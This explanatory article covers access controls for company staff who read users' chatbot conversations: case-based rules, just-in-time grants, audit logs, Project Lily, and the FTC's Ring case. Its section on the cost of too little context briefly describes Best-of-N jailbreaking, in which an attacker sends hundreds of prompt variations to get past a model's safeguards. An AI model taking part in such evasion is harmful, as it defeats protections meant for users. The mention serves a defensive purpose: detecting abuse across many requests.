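# Least-privilege access, just-in-time grants and audit logs for staff who read users' AI chats

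## Who reads users' chats with an AI, and what can go wrong?

Least-privilege access, just-in-time grants and audit logs are security controls that an organisation places on its own staff. At an AI company, they govern who may open users' conversations with its chatbot. A reviewer is an employee or contractor whose job includes reading those conversations. Some of the chats reviewers read are flagged, meaning that an automated classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "possible threat of violence") or a report from another person has marked them for possible human review.

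The principle behind these controls is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle does not presume that anyone is dishonest. A reviewer judging one flagged chat should get access only to that chat and whatever else the judgement needs.

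Organizations usually fall short of least privilege by allowing standing access, which is permission that stays active whether or not the holder has a task that needs it. A just-in-time grant is permission that someone requests for a stated purpose and that expires automatically. An audit log records who opened which data, when, through which tool and for what stated reason.

### How a person comes to read a chat

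OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, publishes a fairly complete list of reasons for opening user content. It said on its consumer services help page, as of 2 December 2026, that authorised staff and outside service providers may do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or troubleshoot the product, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It also said that it limits access to people who need it and logs every access.

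Safety review is the kind of staff access that users can do least to prevent. A flagged chat can reach a human reader at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated on 4 May 2026, describes automated detection, reports from users and human review of flagged content. According to the 19 June 2026 version of Anthropic's consumer privacy page, its employees cannot open conversations by default. The exceptions are when a user consents while giving feedback and when Anthropic has to enforce its Usage Policy. In the second case, designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read conversations on a need-to-know basis.

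Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* summarises Google's and Microsoft's consumer rules as of early November 2026. Google may keep Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even when a user has turned activity history off, and some human review can still happen to protect users and systems. Microsoft says users of its Copilot assistant cannot opt out of all human review, because it needs some to investigate suspected violations of its code of conduct.

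Staff who are not reviewers may also read chats during support and incident work, such as an engineer investigating a bug. OpenAI allows this when a user asks for help and when it is troubleshooting the product, even without a user's request. Anthropic's June page has no equivalent exception for consumer accounts. Tom's Guide names troubleshooting as one purpose of human review across the industry, but does not specify when a Google or Microsoft engineer may open a chat for it.

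In rating work, a reviewer reads a conversation and grades the chatbot's answers, and the company uses the grades to improve its models. OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT* (version of 4 November 2026). Users can opt out, but giving a thumbs up or thumbs down can still send the entire conversation to training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 16 August 2026). Sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users help with more sensitive cybersecurity work, can also be used for training after an opt-out. Neither page mentions human readers. Users have to find a separate consumer page to learn that "improving the model" can involve one.

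When a user allows Anthropic to use chats for improvement, the company separates them from the user's ID before any review and restricts access to a small number of people involved in model training, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* (version of 17 August 2026). The June page's two exceptions are therefore not a complete list. Google also disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them, according to Tom's Guide, but it can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Microsoft has people review some Copilot conversations for product improvement.

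The consumer pages contain little about legal demands. OpenAI lists "legal matters" without elaborating. Anthropic's two pages do not mention legal demands, though Anthropic, like any other company, is bound by a valid court order. Tom's Guide reports that Microsoft's training opt-out does not stop compliance uses, and it has nothing specific on court orders to Google.

Business customers mostly get narrower terms. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or from its API (which lets other companies' software use its models) unless the customer opts in. This default rules out reading chats to rate them for training, but not reading them for other reasons. According to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, as captured on 26 July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, authorised employees can access API data for engineering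 support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and specialised contractors can also have access. Usercentrics describes tighter conditions for ChatGPT Enterprise, where employees may open conversations to resolve incidents, to recover them with the customer's explicit permission, or where the law requires it. Its summary still uses the product name ChatGPT Team, so it may be out of date.

Anthropic publishes separate terms for its commercial products, including rules for the data it retains, and Microsoft has an approval process for engineers who need access to some business customers' data. Some customers also negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. Tom's Guide offers only a general warning about Google's business products, that such protections vary by product and authorised people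 may still be able to see the data.

### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, Cox (2026) reported on the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read a stream of ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. His article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, uses OpenAI's internal name for the work and draws on leaked internal documents and real users' prompts.

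International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that a firm called Crossing Hurdles recruited some of the contractors and that Mercor, an AI-training company, handled their pay, which one contractor put at more than $50 an hour. For each conversation, a contractor summarized what the user was trying to do, then scored several versions of the chatbot's reply from one to seven. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, this work is separate from safety review. A Project Lily contractor could therefore read a chat even if no one suspected the user of wrongdoing.

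The contractors did not see usernames, but each conversation came with a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's past use of ChatGPT that could include personal context and sometimes location. Before a chat reached them, OpenAI ran it through its Privacy Filter, a model that masks personal details. OpenAI conceded to 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations.

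In its announcement of the filter, OpenAI reports that the public version caught about 98 percent of the personal details in a standard benchmark. If the filter had a 2 percent chance of missing each detail, independently of the others, at least one would remain in about 18 percent of chats that contained ten. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally and gives no score for it in the announcement. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 54 to 96 percent on one specialised task.

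The larger gap is probably in what the filter covers. Its eight categories are names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. They do not include diagnoses, or accounts of a dispute at a small workplace, which a colleague could recognise from a few lines. OpenAI says that the filter is not an anonymisation tool, although press accounts called the chats "anonymised".

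404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a help page which says that humans may review content to improve models. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but in a place where few users would look. OpenAI then changed its help page on opting out, again without mentioning human readers. International Business Times reports that chats from before a user opts out stay eligible for review.

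Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, argued that disclosure on a help page may not be enough in Europe. She cited a September 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people before it passes their data on, even if the recipient cannot identify them. Applying that judgment to Project Lily is her own interpretation, not a court's.

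Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it too has people review chats to improve Claude, from users who have switched the relevant setting on.

### One flagged chat, from classifier to decision

Suppose a novelist asks ChatGPT how a character could poison a colleague without arousing suspicion. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, sets out the stages that follow when a system flags a chat like hers. It does not describe the internal tools, so some of the weak points below are possible problems for any such process, not known faults at OpenAI.

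Automated systems scan the chat, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known harmful ones. Often no person reads it. OpenAI says on another help page that it typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply. If a person does read the chat, the novelist has lost some privacy to a false alarm, and a more sensitive classifier would expose more people like her.

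The chat then waits for a reviewer. If reviewers work from a shared list, anyone with access to the list can open her chat, even if they never handle the case. In an earlier statement, which Al-Sibai reported for Futurism, OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team" authorized to ban accounts. Keeping the team small limits how many people can read chats, but it doesn't limit how much each of them can read.

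The reviewer assesses the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time. This step can expose the most chats, and the post sets no limit on how far back a reviewer may go. OpenAI has a good reason for looking more widely, since a classifier can detect a signal without identifying intent, and three earlier chats about plot structure would clear the novelist at once. But the reviewer may also find chats about her divorce in the same history.

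A reviewer who dismisses the case no longer needs to read her chats, but could return to them next month if the access has no expiry. If the reviewer escalates the case, an investigator examines it more closely using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Each of them might need only the worrying passages and a short summary, yet receive her entire history.

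Banning a user leads to more chats being read. OpenAI also bans the user's other accounts, so someone has to identify them, and a wrong match could expose a stranger's chats. If the novelist appeals, OpenAI reviews the case again.

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Its access controls and logs no longer apply to any copy of the data it hands over. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI published no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many chats its reviewers read to make these referrals.

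Staff may also read a flagged chat after the decision. Anthropic says on its August page that it may use flagged conversations for safety research and to improve its safety models. Engineers and researchers doing that work may need many chats at once, but they seldom need to know which users the chats came from.

### The threats

People misuse this kind of access for different reasons, and a control that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

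Misuse out of curiosity is the least deliberate kind. A staff member looks up a celebrity's chats, or opens a chat that colleagues have been joking about. They gain only a minute's entertainment, so a small obstacle, or the thought that a manager might notice, could well be enough to stop them.

A staff member who stalks someone, such as a former partner or a neighbour, needs a way to find that person's chats, so search by name or email address is the main concern. Separating chats from accounts helps a good deal, though a staff member who knows the victim may still recognise them from what a chat describes.

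Leaking means passing chats to outsiders, as happened with Project Lily. 404 Media saw real prompts, so somebody with access had presumably shown it users' words. The public may have been better off for knowing about the programme, but the people who wrote those prompts had no say in whether they were shared. In the article, Cox invites other reviewers to get in touch from a non-work device, which an employer would not normally monitor.

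In a bribery case, an outsider chooses the target and pays someone who already has access. A fraudster might want account details, or a rival firm might want information about an unannounced product. The insider can often give a plausible work reason for opening the chat, and the bribe helps offset the risk of losing the job.

A government can seek users' chats through pressure instead of a court order, which the company's lawyers could check and contest. It may pressure an employee who has family in that country, or make an informal request that the company feels unable to refuse. An employee pressured in this way may fear the government much more than dismissal.

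An outsider can steal a staff account without help from a disloyal employee. The thief can then open whatever the account's owner could, and the audit log records the owner's name. Contractors add to this risk because they bring in other companies' accounts and computers. International Business Times notes that Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach involving the firm. The breach was unconnected to Project Lily and is not evidence that anyone obtained ChatGPT conversations.

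Staff reading more than they need to in good faith is the case closest to what Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. A conscientious reviewer reads a year of someone's chats to be sure of one decision, or an engineer pulls a thousand conversations to find a bug that ten would have revealed. Narrower permissions work better here than warnings and penalties, which have little effect on people who believe they are doing their job well. This may be the most common problem, but that is a guess, since none of the company statements above includes a count of accesses or misuse.

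### An invented company

A hypothetical company stores 10 million chats and gives 200 staff (40 reviewers and 160 engineers) standing access to all of them. It uses role-based access control, which attaches permissions to job roles, so a newly hired engineer can read every chat from the first day.

Each reviewer opens 60 chats a day on 250 working days, or 15,000 a year. Together the 40 reviewers make

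40 × 60 × 250 = 600,000 accesses a year.

Even if each of those accesses were to a different chat, the reviewers would open 6 percent of the store in a year. A single reviewer would open at most 0.15 percent of it, but would have permission to open all of it.

The engineers are 80 percent of the people with access, but they made none of the 600,000 accesses. An access review, a periodic check of who holds which permissions that removes those no longer needed, would probably start with them. Until then, a thief who steals any one of the 200 accounts can open all 10 million chats.

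## How are reviewers limited to the chats they need?

Even if the invented company took standing access away from its engineers, each of the 40 reviewers could open all 10 million chats but would need only 60 a day. To limit reviewers to the chats they need, the company needs an access rule based on the reviewer's case as well as their job.

### What a role can express

David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn published the original formal model of role-based access control in 1992, according to *Role-Based Access Control*, a history kept by NIST, the US standards institute. In their model, people get access only by taking on a role that they are entitled to hold and that permits what they want to do.

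Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, expanded the idea into a family of models. The basic one has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A session is a period of work by one logged-in user, who can switch on some or all of the roles they hold. A list called UA records which users hold which roles, and a second list, PA, records which permissions belong to which roles. A session s can use a permission p only if

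there is a role r, active in s, with (user(s), r) in UA and (p, r) in PA.

The model links users to permissions only through roles, which makes permissions much easier to manage. If 40 reviewers each need the same 25 permissions, assigning them directly takes 40 × 25 = 1,000 links, while using a single role takes 40 + 25 = 65. According to *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999), more links between users and permissions increase the risk that people keep rights they should have lost. When a reviewer moves to the sales team, a manager only has to remove one role.

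Sessions help when someone does two jobs. An employee who reviews chats in the morning and tests software in the afternoon can switch off the reviewer role after lunch. If switching it back on requires a fresh login, an attacker who hijacks the afternoon session can't read any chats.

A role permits a type of action, so a reviewer whose role is "read chats for safety review" can read every chat in the store. The company could create a separate role for each case, but at 600,000 cases a year it would soon have too many roles to manage, nearly all with a single member.

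### Tying access to a case

A narrower rule keeps the role as its first condition and adds two more. The software opens a chat only if:

1. the reviewer holds the safety reviewer role and has it switched on;
2. the system has assigned that reviewer a case that is still open; and
3. the chat belongs to that case.

Security engineers call this approach attribute-based access control because the access decision uses facts about the person, the data and the task as well as the person's role.

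The third condition is probably the easiest to leave out. A tool might require the number of an open case but never check that the chat belongs to that case. A reviewer could then enter the number of a case they are working on and read a neighbour's chats. The check also has to run on the system that stores the chats, because anyone who can reach the database another way can bypass a check that runs only in the review tool.

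Each case assignment links a person directly to data, and roles were supposed to reduce the number of such links. The company would create 40 × 60 = 2,400 assignments every working day. This is manageable only if software both creates and removes them, so that access ends automatically when a case closes.

The effect of each step is measured by the number of reader-chat pairs, each consisting of one staff member and one chat that person could open. The table assumes that each case contains one chat and that the company divides its reviewers into four queues of equal size.

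| Who can open what | Calculation | Possible pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All staff, every chat | 200 × 10,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 |
| Reviewers only, every chat | 40 × 10,000,000 | 400,000,000 |
| Reviewers only, a shared list of one day's flagged chats | 40 × 2,400 | 96,000 |
| Four specialist queues | 4 × 10 × 600 | 24,000 |
| One assigned reviewer for each chat | 2,400 × 1 | 2,400 |

The first two totals apply at any moment and the other three to a day's work. Most of the reduction comes from restricting reviewers to flagged chats, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of more than 4,000. Specialist queues then cut it by a factor of four and individual assignment by a factor of ten. If reviewers handle one case at a time, only 40 pairs are open at any moment, and someone who steals a reviewer's account gets one chat immediately instead of 10 million.

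These numbers overstate how much safer users are, because flagged chats are more likely than others to be about suicide, violence or sexual abuse. The 2,400 that stay open each day therefore probably include some of the most sensitive chats in the store.

### Queues, assignment and search

A specialist queue holds flagged chats of one kind, such as threats of violence or requests for malware, and only reviewers trained in that subject receive them. Someone who judges malware requests then has no access to chats about self-harm. A very small queue can make it more likely that a reviewer knows the person who wrote the chat. For example, if only two reviewers read Icelandic, every flagged chat in Icelandic goes to one of them.

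Reviewers should not be able to choose their cases. Someone who wants to read a particular flagged chat can pick it from a shared list, but if the software assigns cases at random among ten reviewers, that person has a 1 in 10 chance of receiving it. A skip button weakens this protection, since a reviewer may keep skipping until that chat comes up. Reviewers need a way to pass on a case, for instance when the material is too distressing, so a cap on skips makes more sense than a ban.

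A jealous reviewer might also report an ex-partner's account in the hope of being assigned the case. The software can block reviewers from receiving cases they reported, but it will not detect a reviewer who reports from a private email address.

Free-text search would undo most of these limits, because searching by name, email address or phrase lets a reviewer start from a person instead of a case. Most reviewers don't need it, but some investigators do, because they have to find a banned user's other accounts or answer a court order about a named customer. The company can give those investigators a separate role that allows searches only inside an open case, using account details already in that case.

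Before the system assigns a case, a conflict-of-interest check compares the account holder with people connected to the reviewer. It should work reasonably well for colleagues, whom the company can identify from its records, and for relatives the reviewer has declared. It will miss most ex-partners and neighbours. The company could ask reviewers to list them, but it would then hold a sensitive file on its staff's private lives. Reviewers therefore need a way to hand back a case when they recognise someone, although by then they have read part of the chat.

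### Hidden identities and staged disclosure

Software has to do the conflict check, because reviewers should not see whose account they are judging. The review tool can show a case number instead of the username and email address, and replace personal details in the chat with consistent labels such as "Person 1" and "Address 1". A reviewer can then see that a user has threatened the same person three times, and that the user knows where that person lives, without learning the name or the street. Only someone preparing a report to the police needs the real details, and the tool can reveal them then.

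Redaction tools, including OpenAI's filter, can miss identifying details. They can also remove evidence that reviewers need. If a user asks which chemicals to buy from a particular shop, a reviewer may need the shop's name to tell whether the plan is realistic.

Staged disclosure limits how much a reviewer sees at once and requires a reason for each step. The reviewer starts with an excerpt, perhaps the flagged message and a few messages on either side. If that does not settle the case, they can open the whole chat. If the chat leaves a specific question, they can ask for the account's history.

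The last step matters most, because a history is so much larger than a chat. The 2,400 openings in the table cover only the flagged chats themselves. Suppose each account at the invented company also has 200 other chats. If every case came with the full history, reviewers could open

2,400 × 200 = 480,000

further chats a day, or nearly 5 percent of the store. Now suppose that reviewers settle 1,800 cases from the excerpt, open the whole chat in the other 600 and ask for the history in 60 of those. The further chats fall to 60 × 200 = 12,000 a day, which is still five times the number of flagged chats. If the system selects only the ten most relevant chats from each history, the total drops to 600. A company that has already built queues would therefore gain more by restricting histories than by adding further queues.

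### The cost of too little context

Narrow access can hurt users as well as protect them. A reviewer who sees an excerpt from the novelist's chat but not the plot outline at the start might ban her or, worse, report her to the police.

Too little context can also hide misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. A reviewer who sees only one variation may notice only an oddly worded question. Anthropic says espionage and data extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

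This is a good reason to give reviewers more than one chat, but they don't necessarily need to browse freely. Anthropic's classifiers look for such patterns automatically. Software that has found 300 variations of a prompt can put all of them, or a sample, into a single case. The third condition still holds, because the reviewer can open only the chats that a classifier selected for the case. This can fail when an attacker spreads the work over several accounts and the classifier doesn't connect them. An investigator may then have to search for the link.

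Most mistakes in staged disclosure will come from reviewers who feel sure after reading the excerpt and so never ask for more. If excerpts mislead reviewers in 2 percent of the 1,800 cases a day that they settle from the excerpt alone, the company makes 36 wrong decisions a day, or 9,000 a year. Appeals would reveal some of the wrongful bans but none of the missed threats, because a user whose case a reviewer wrongly dismisses has no reason to complain.

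To check whether the excerpts are long enough, the company could give a random 5 percent of those cases to a second reviewer, who reads the whole chat. That would expose another 90 chats a day, which seems justified. The amount of context required should also depend on what is at stake. A reviewer might dismiss a suspected spam case after reading only an excerpt, but should read the whole chat before banning anyone, contacting the police or dismissing a threat of violence.

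### The Ring case

Ring sells home security cameras, which customers often put in bedrooms and nurseries. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) that before September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could view every customer's videos. It also alleged that until July 2017 Ring had no technical or procedural restrictions on employees downloading or transferring the videos. Ring settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

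The FTC gave two examples of access that went beyond the job. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch footage from inside bedrooms. A customer service agent who needed one customer's videos to fix a problem could open those of thousands of people who had never asked for help. A role limited to outdoor footage could have solved the engineer's case, but the agent's access needed a rule tied to the customer who had called.

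When a job gives staff access to everything, a manager can easily mistake spying for work. Between June and August 2017, an employee watched thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A female co-worker noticed and reported him, but her supervisor first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor didn't take the report further until he noticed that the man was watching only "pretty girls".

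Ring responded in September 2017 by requiring customer service agents to get the customer's consent, but hundreds of other staff kept access to all the videos. In January 2018, another employee used a female colleague's email address to look up her camera and watched her stored recordings. Neither man had to bypass a control. Requiring an open case would have stopped both of them, as would the cruder step of removing the ability to look up cameras by name or email address.

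Other incidents would have been harder to prevent this way. In February 2018, a contractor built an unauthorised connection to Ring's services to try to reach customers' videos. A check inside a review tool would not have blocked this. In May 2018, an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband. The FTC does not say whether the employee had a work reason to open the recordings. If the employee did, a case rule would have allowed the access and could not have prevented the disclosure.

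In February 2018, Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need for, and a year later it required the customer's consent for most staff access. According to the FTC, Ring discovered the known cases of spying only because people reported them. The agency thought it highly likely that many others went undetected, so the known cases don't show how common the spying was.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) settled the case on 16 June. Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and annotated for research. It also had to delete models developed from those recordings, unless this was technically infeasible. It must run a privacy and security programme for 20 years, with regular checks by an outside assessor.

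The order permits staff to view private recordings for five reasons:

- a legal requirement, such as a court order or a search warrant;
- an investigation of suspected or actual illegal activity;
- the protection of Ring's legal rights;
- the prevention of physical or other harm, or of financial loss; and
- the user's express consent.

Staff who view recordings must be trained and must attest that they will view them only for the purpose Ring has specified. Ring must limit each person's access to what the job requires, check at least once a year whether they still need it, and log every recording they open.

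These requirements are much stricter than Ring's earlier practice, but they mostly restrict access by job. The order does not require software to check that a recording belongs to a case the employee is working on, although Ring could comply that way. The attestation seems the weakest part, because Ring's employees had already signed an agreement prohibiting misuse of data when the spying took place.

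### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

In the security measures for its business services agreement, OpenAI (2024) said that employee access follows the principle of least privilege, and that only employees whose jobs involve helping to deliver its services get credentials for the systems that run them. It grants internal access by role, has a process for approving requests to reach services that store customer data, and periodically audits whether each person's access suits their role. It also uses staff roles to restrict access to data stored for different purposes.

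All of these measures limit access by role. A large engineering department could fit the description "supporting the delivery of services". The agreement does not mention assigning individual cases, so it does not commit OpenAI to doing that, though OpenAI may well do it internally.

Anthropic has become more specific about staff access to consumer chats. A July 2025 copy of its *Who can view my conversations?* said only that a limited number of staff had access, for "explicit business purposes". Anthropic also says, on the June 2026 page that reserves enforcement reviews for designated staff, that employee access to its systems follows least privilege.

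Anthropic's most detailed rules apply to a narrower group, organisations that normally have zero data retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept these organisations' prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days when they use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, in a copy from 24 November 2026, lists six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and offers some eligible customers a temporary exemption. The rules on who may read the retained data do not cover people who use Claude on a consumer plan.

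Anthropic has changed those rules at least once. The earliest of three dated copies is from 9 June, the day the policy took effect, when lebovic shared the page on the forum Hacker News in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic said then that employees could not open a conversation unless it was "flagged for potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Only a small set of approved reviewers could read these conversations, using tools that prevented export, copying and downloading.

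Anthropic removed the promise about copying from *Data retention practices for Covered Models* between 9 June and 26 July, and the version stored on 23 October doesn't have it either. Anthropic may have kept the feature itself, though it would not stop a reviewer from photographing the screen. All three versions describe a small set of approved reviewers and a log of every access that reviewers cannot suppress or modify.

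Anthropic also loosened the conditions for reading a chat. The June version of the page listed two, a flag for serious harm or a written request. Since July, the page has said that human review can happen only through a "controlled access path", for example when automated systems flag content for potential harm. The new wording drops "serious" and gives the flag only as an example, so a customer reading the October page can no longer tell when a reviewer could open its data.

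The October page also allows Anthropic to keep data beyond 30 days if its automated systems have flagged it, whereas in June the data had to be part of a safety investigation. The November list of covered models still refers to an investigation. A false alarm might therefore be enough to keep a chat longer under the October page but not under the November list.

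## How long should access last?

The case rule already ends a reviewer's access to a chat when the case closes. It doesn't cover the invented company's 160 engineers, who have no cases in the review queue. Occasionally one of them needs to read chats, for instance to find out why the chatbot keeps answering Polish users in Czech. With standing access, all 160 could open every chat all week, even though this work takes only a few hours. A just-in-time grant gives one engineer access to the relevant chats and ends it after a set time.

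### From request to later review

When the engineer tries to open a chat, the system refuses and offers her a request form. She lists the chats she needs, the bug report number, her reason and how long she expects to take. Real forms can be just as short. An engineer at Microsoft 365, which sells email and office software to businesses, gives the customer's name, the service request number and how long the work should take, according to Microsoft's *Introduction to Customer Lockbox*.

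The bug number is more useful than the written reason because software can check it. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, calls this kind of reference a structured justification. If a support agent enters a customer's case number, Google's software can confirm that the data belongs to the customer who opened the case. It could do little to check a free-text reason such as "debugging", although having to write one may make some people reconsider.

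The system then tests the request against fixed rules. For Microsoft 365, Microsoft lists six conditions. The engineer must

- have an eligible account;
- belong to the role that matches the work;
- ask for no more than the maximum time;
- have a legitimate business justification;
- need something within their scope of work; and
- get a manager's approval.

Software can probably check four of these conditions on its own, but a person has to judge whether the justification is legitimate, and the last condition is by definition a person's decision.

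After approval, the system issues a short-lived credential, a digital pass that specifies who the engineer is, which chats she may open and when it expires. The storage system should check the pass every time she opens a chat, not only when she logs in. Microsoft 365's remote desktop sessions can last 24 hours, so a one-hour permission checked only at login could allow a full day's access. Microsoft says, though, that it revokes access when the approved time ends.

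The session can also limit what the engineer does with the data. Microsoft 365 staff who use remote desktop have to connect from special laptops with disabled USB ports, no email and restricted web browsing, which makes it harder to copy data off the laptop. Idle sessions disconnect after 15 minutes, which shortens the time in which a passer-by could use an unattended screen.

Access ends automatically when the grant expires, so nobody has to remember to remove it. If the engineer needs longer, she has to ask again, and her second request may lead the approver to wonder why a small bug is taking all afternoon.

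Later, someone compares what she asked for with what she opened. If the bug affected Polish users and she read twenty chats in English, she should have to explain why. The company can also use the requests to see why staff repeatedly need chats. If engineers ask for them every week to fix the same kind of bug, the company could build a tool that finds those bugs without showing anyone the text. Barrett and colleagues recommend using records of temporary access this way to reduce requests over time.

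### The hours that a grant removes

One way to measure standing access is in account-hours, where one account-hour is an hour during which one account can open chats. An account with standing access adds 168 account-hours a week, including nights and weekends. Suppose that each week the engineers at the invented company need eight one-hour grants and each reviewer works 40 hours.

| Staff | Standing access | Just-in-time grants |
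| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 engineers | 160 × 168 = 26,880 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| 40 reviewers | 40 × 168 = 6,720 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 |
| Total account-hours a week | 33,600 | 1,608 |

The engineers' total access time falls by 99.97 percent, but the reviewers' falls by only 76 percent because they need access on every shift. Someone who steals an engineer's account at a random moment has a 1 in 3,360 chance of finding an active grant. With a reviewer's account the chance is about 1 in 4, and the thief can improve those odds by waiting until Monday morning. The time limits don't hinder a dishonest reviewer, who snoops during working hours.

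Just-in-time grants remove nearly all occasional access but do much less to limit access for people who read chats for a living. For them, the company has to rely mainly on the case rule, though it can also schedule their access to match their shifts. Barrett and colleagues describe two forms of temporary access, scheduled access and access on request.

Account-hours ignore how many chats each account can open, and this can reverse the ranking. If each of the eight grants opened the whole store, the engineers would have

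8 × 10,000,000 = 80,000,000

chat-hours a week, where a chat-hour is one account's ability to open one chat for one hour. Reviewers who can open one chat at a time have 1,600 between them. Eight hours of engineering would then expose 50,000 times as much as a full week of safety review. If each grant covered only 50 chats, the engineers' figure would drop to 400.

A script that copies 100 chats a second could copy 360,000 during a one-hour grant. So a grant needs a cap on the number of chats as well as a time limit, and the cap probably matters more.

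The shortest limit may not be the best one. Suppose that in another week six of the engineers' eight tasks take 20 minutes each and the other two take three hours each. With a one-hour limit, the engineers need 12 approvals and hold access for 12 account-hours. With a four-hour limit, they need only 8 approvals but hold access for 32 account-hours. If they gave up access as soon as they finished each task, they would hold it for 8 account-hours under either limit. A "finished" button could therefore reduce access time more than a shorter limit would, provided people press it. Many won't, so the system could also end a grant when the engineer closes the bug report.

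### Who should approve

Automatic approval is the only realistic choice for reviewers. The invented company's reviewers open 2,400 flagged chats a day, so a manager who spent 30 seconds approving each one would need 20 hours, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to judge a request. Software can apply the case rule immediately.

An automatic rule can't verify that a reason is true. An engineer who wants to read her ex-boyfriend's chats could file a bug report about his account and then ask for access to fix it. The company gets only eight engineering requests a week, so a person can review each one.

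A manager knows what the team is working on and can refuse access requests. But managers also want the bug fixed, and they can misjudge what they see. A Ring supervisor at first called an employee's spying "normal", despite being better placed than most to know that it wasn't. Managers also need someone else to approve their own requests. Microsoft bars Microsoft 365 service staff accounts from holding combinations of roles that would let them approve their own actions.

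A peer often understands the technical work better than the manager does. Barrett and colleagues say that coworkers can spot "even very well-disguised actions", such as repeated emergency access to something a person probably doesn't need. But they are describing team reviews after the event, and it is harder to refuse a request in advance when it comes from someone who sits next to you and will have to approve your own request tomorrow.

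The customer has the strongest claim to decide whether to grant access, and knows whether anyone there asked for help. Microsoft gives customers this decision through Customer Lockbox for Azure, its cloud computing service. If an engineer can't solve a problem with standard tools, the engineer requests more access, and the system checks the scope of the request and how the engineer logged in. Some requests also need approval inside Microsoft. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer gets an email, can look at the original support ticket, and approves or denies the request. The request expires if the customer doesn't answer within four days, or within 12 hours for Microsoft 365.

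Customer approval suits support work but not abuse investigations, because a customer who was planning a fraud would refuse access. Customer Lockbox therefore doesn't apply to emergencies, which include some investigations of security or abuse incidents. It also doesn't apply to external legal demands, or when an engineer sees customer data by accident while troubleshooting.

### How a second approver helps

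Multi-party authorisation requires at least one other person to approve an access before it happens. That person can be a manager, a peer or the customer, but an automatic check doesn't count. Barrett and colleagues expect it to catch honest mistakes, discourage employees who could face discipline and make outside attacks harder, since a thief has to compromise a second person or persuade one to approve the request. It also leaves a record for investigators if the company stores the approvals permanently and protects them from tampering. These measures don't help much if the two people collude.

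The approver needs a specific request. Companies often use multi-party authorisation for broad permissions, such as membership of a group that can reach all their live systems, but the approver then has little idea what the new member will do with that access. A request such as "Open these three chats for one hour to fix bug 4127" is much easier to judge.

In large organisations, the requester and the approver usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into the other and approve the request. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues suggest also asking the requester to confirm on a specially secured phone, a step they call three-factor authorisation. This protects against a widespread break-in but not, by itself, against a dishonest employee, who will confirm the request.

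The most common failure is likely to be that an engineer does not dare to refuse a request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". Barrett and colleagues recommend letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. They also advise companies not to build an approval system until people are able to say no.

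Approvers can also stop reading the requests. A low refusal rate doesn't prove this, since engineers who know that someone will check may ask only when they have a good reason. The company could find out by mixing in test requests that a careful approver should refuse, such as one citing a bug report about a different product. If managers approved 15 out of 20, the company would know that their approval was a weak safeguard. The test would take very little work, and it would be more informative than a refusal rate because the right answer to each test request is known.

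### Abuse review at Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft is more specific than OpenAI or Anthropic about how its reviewers access a customer's prompts.

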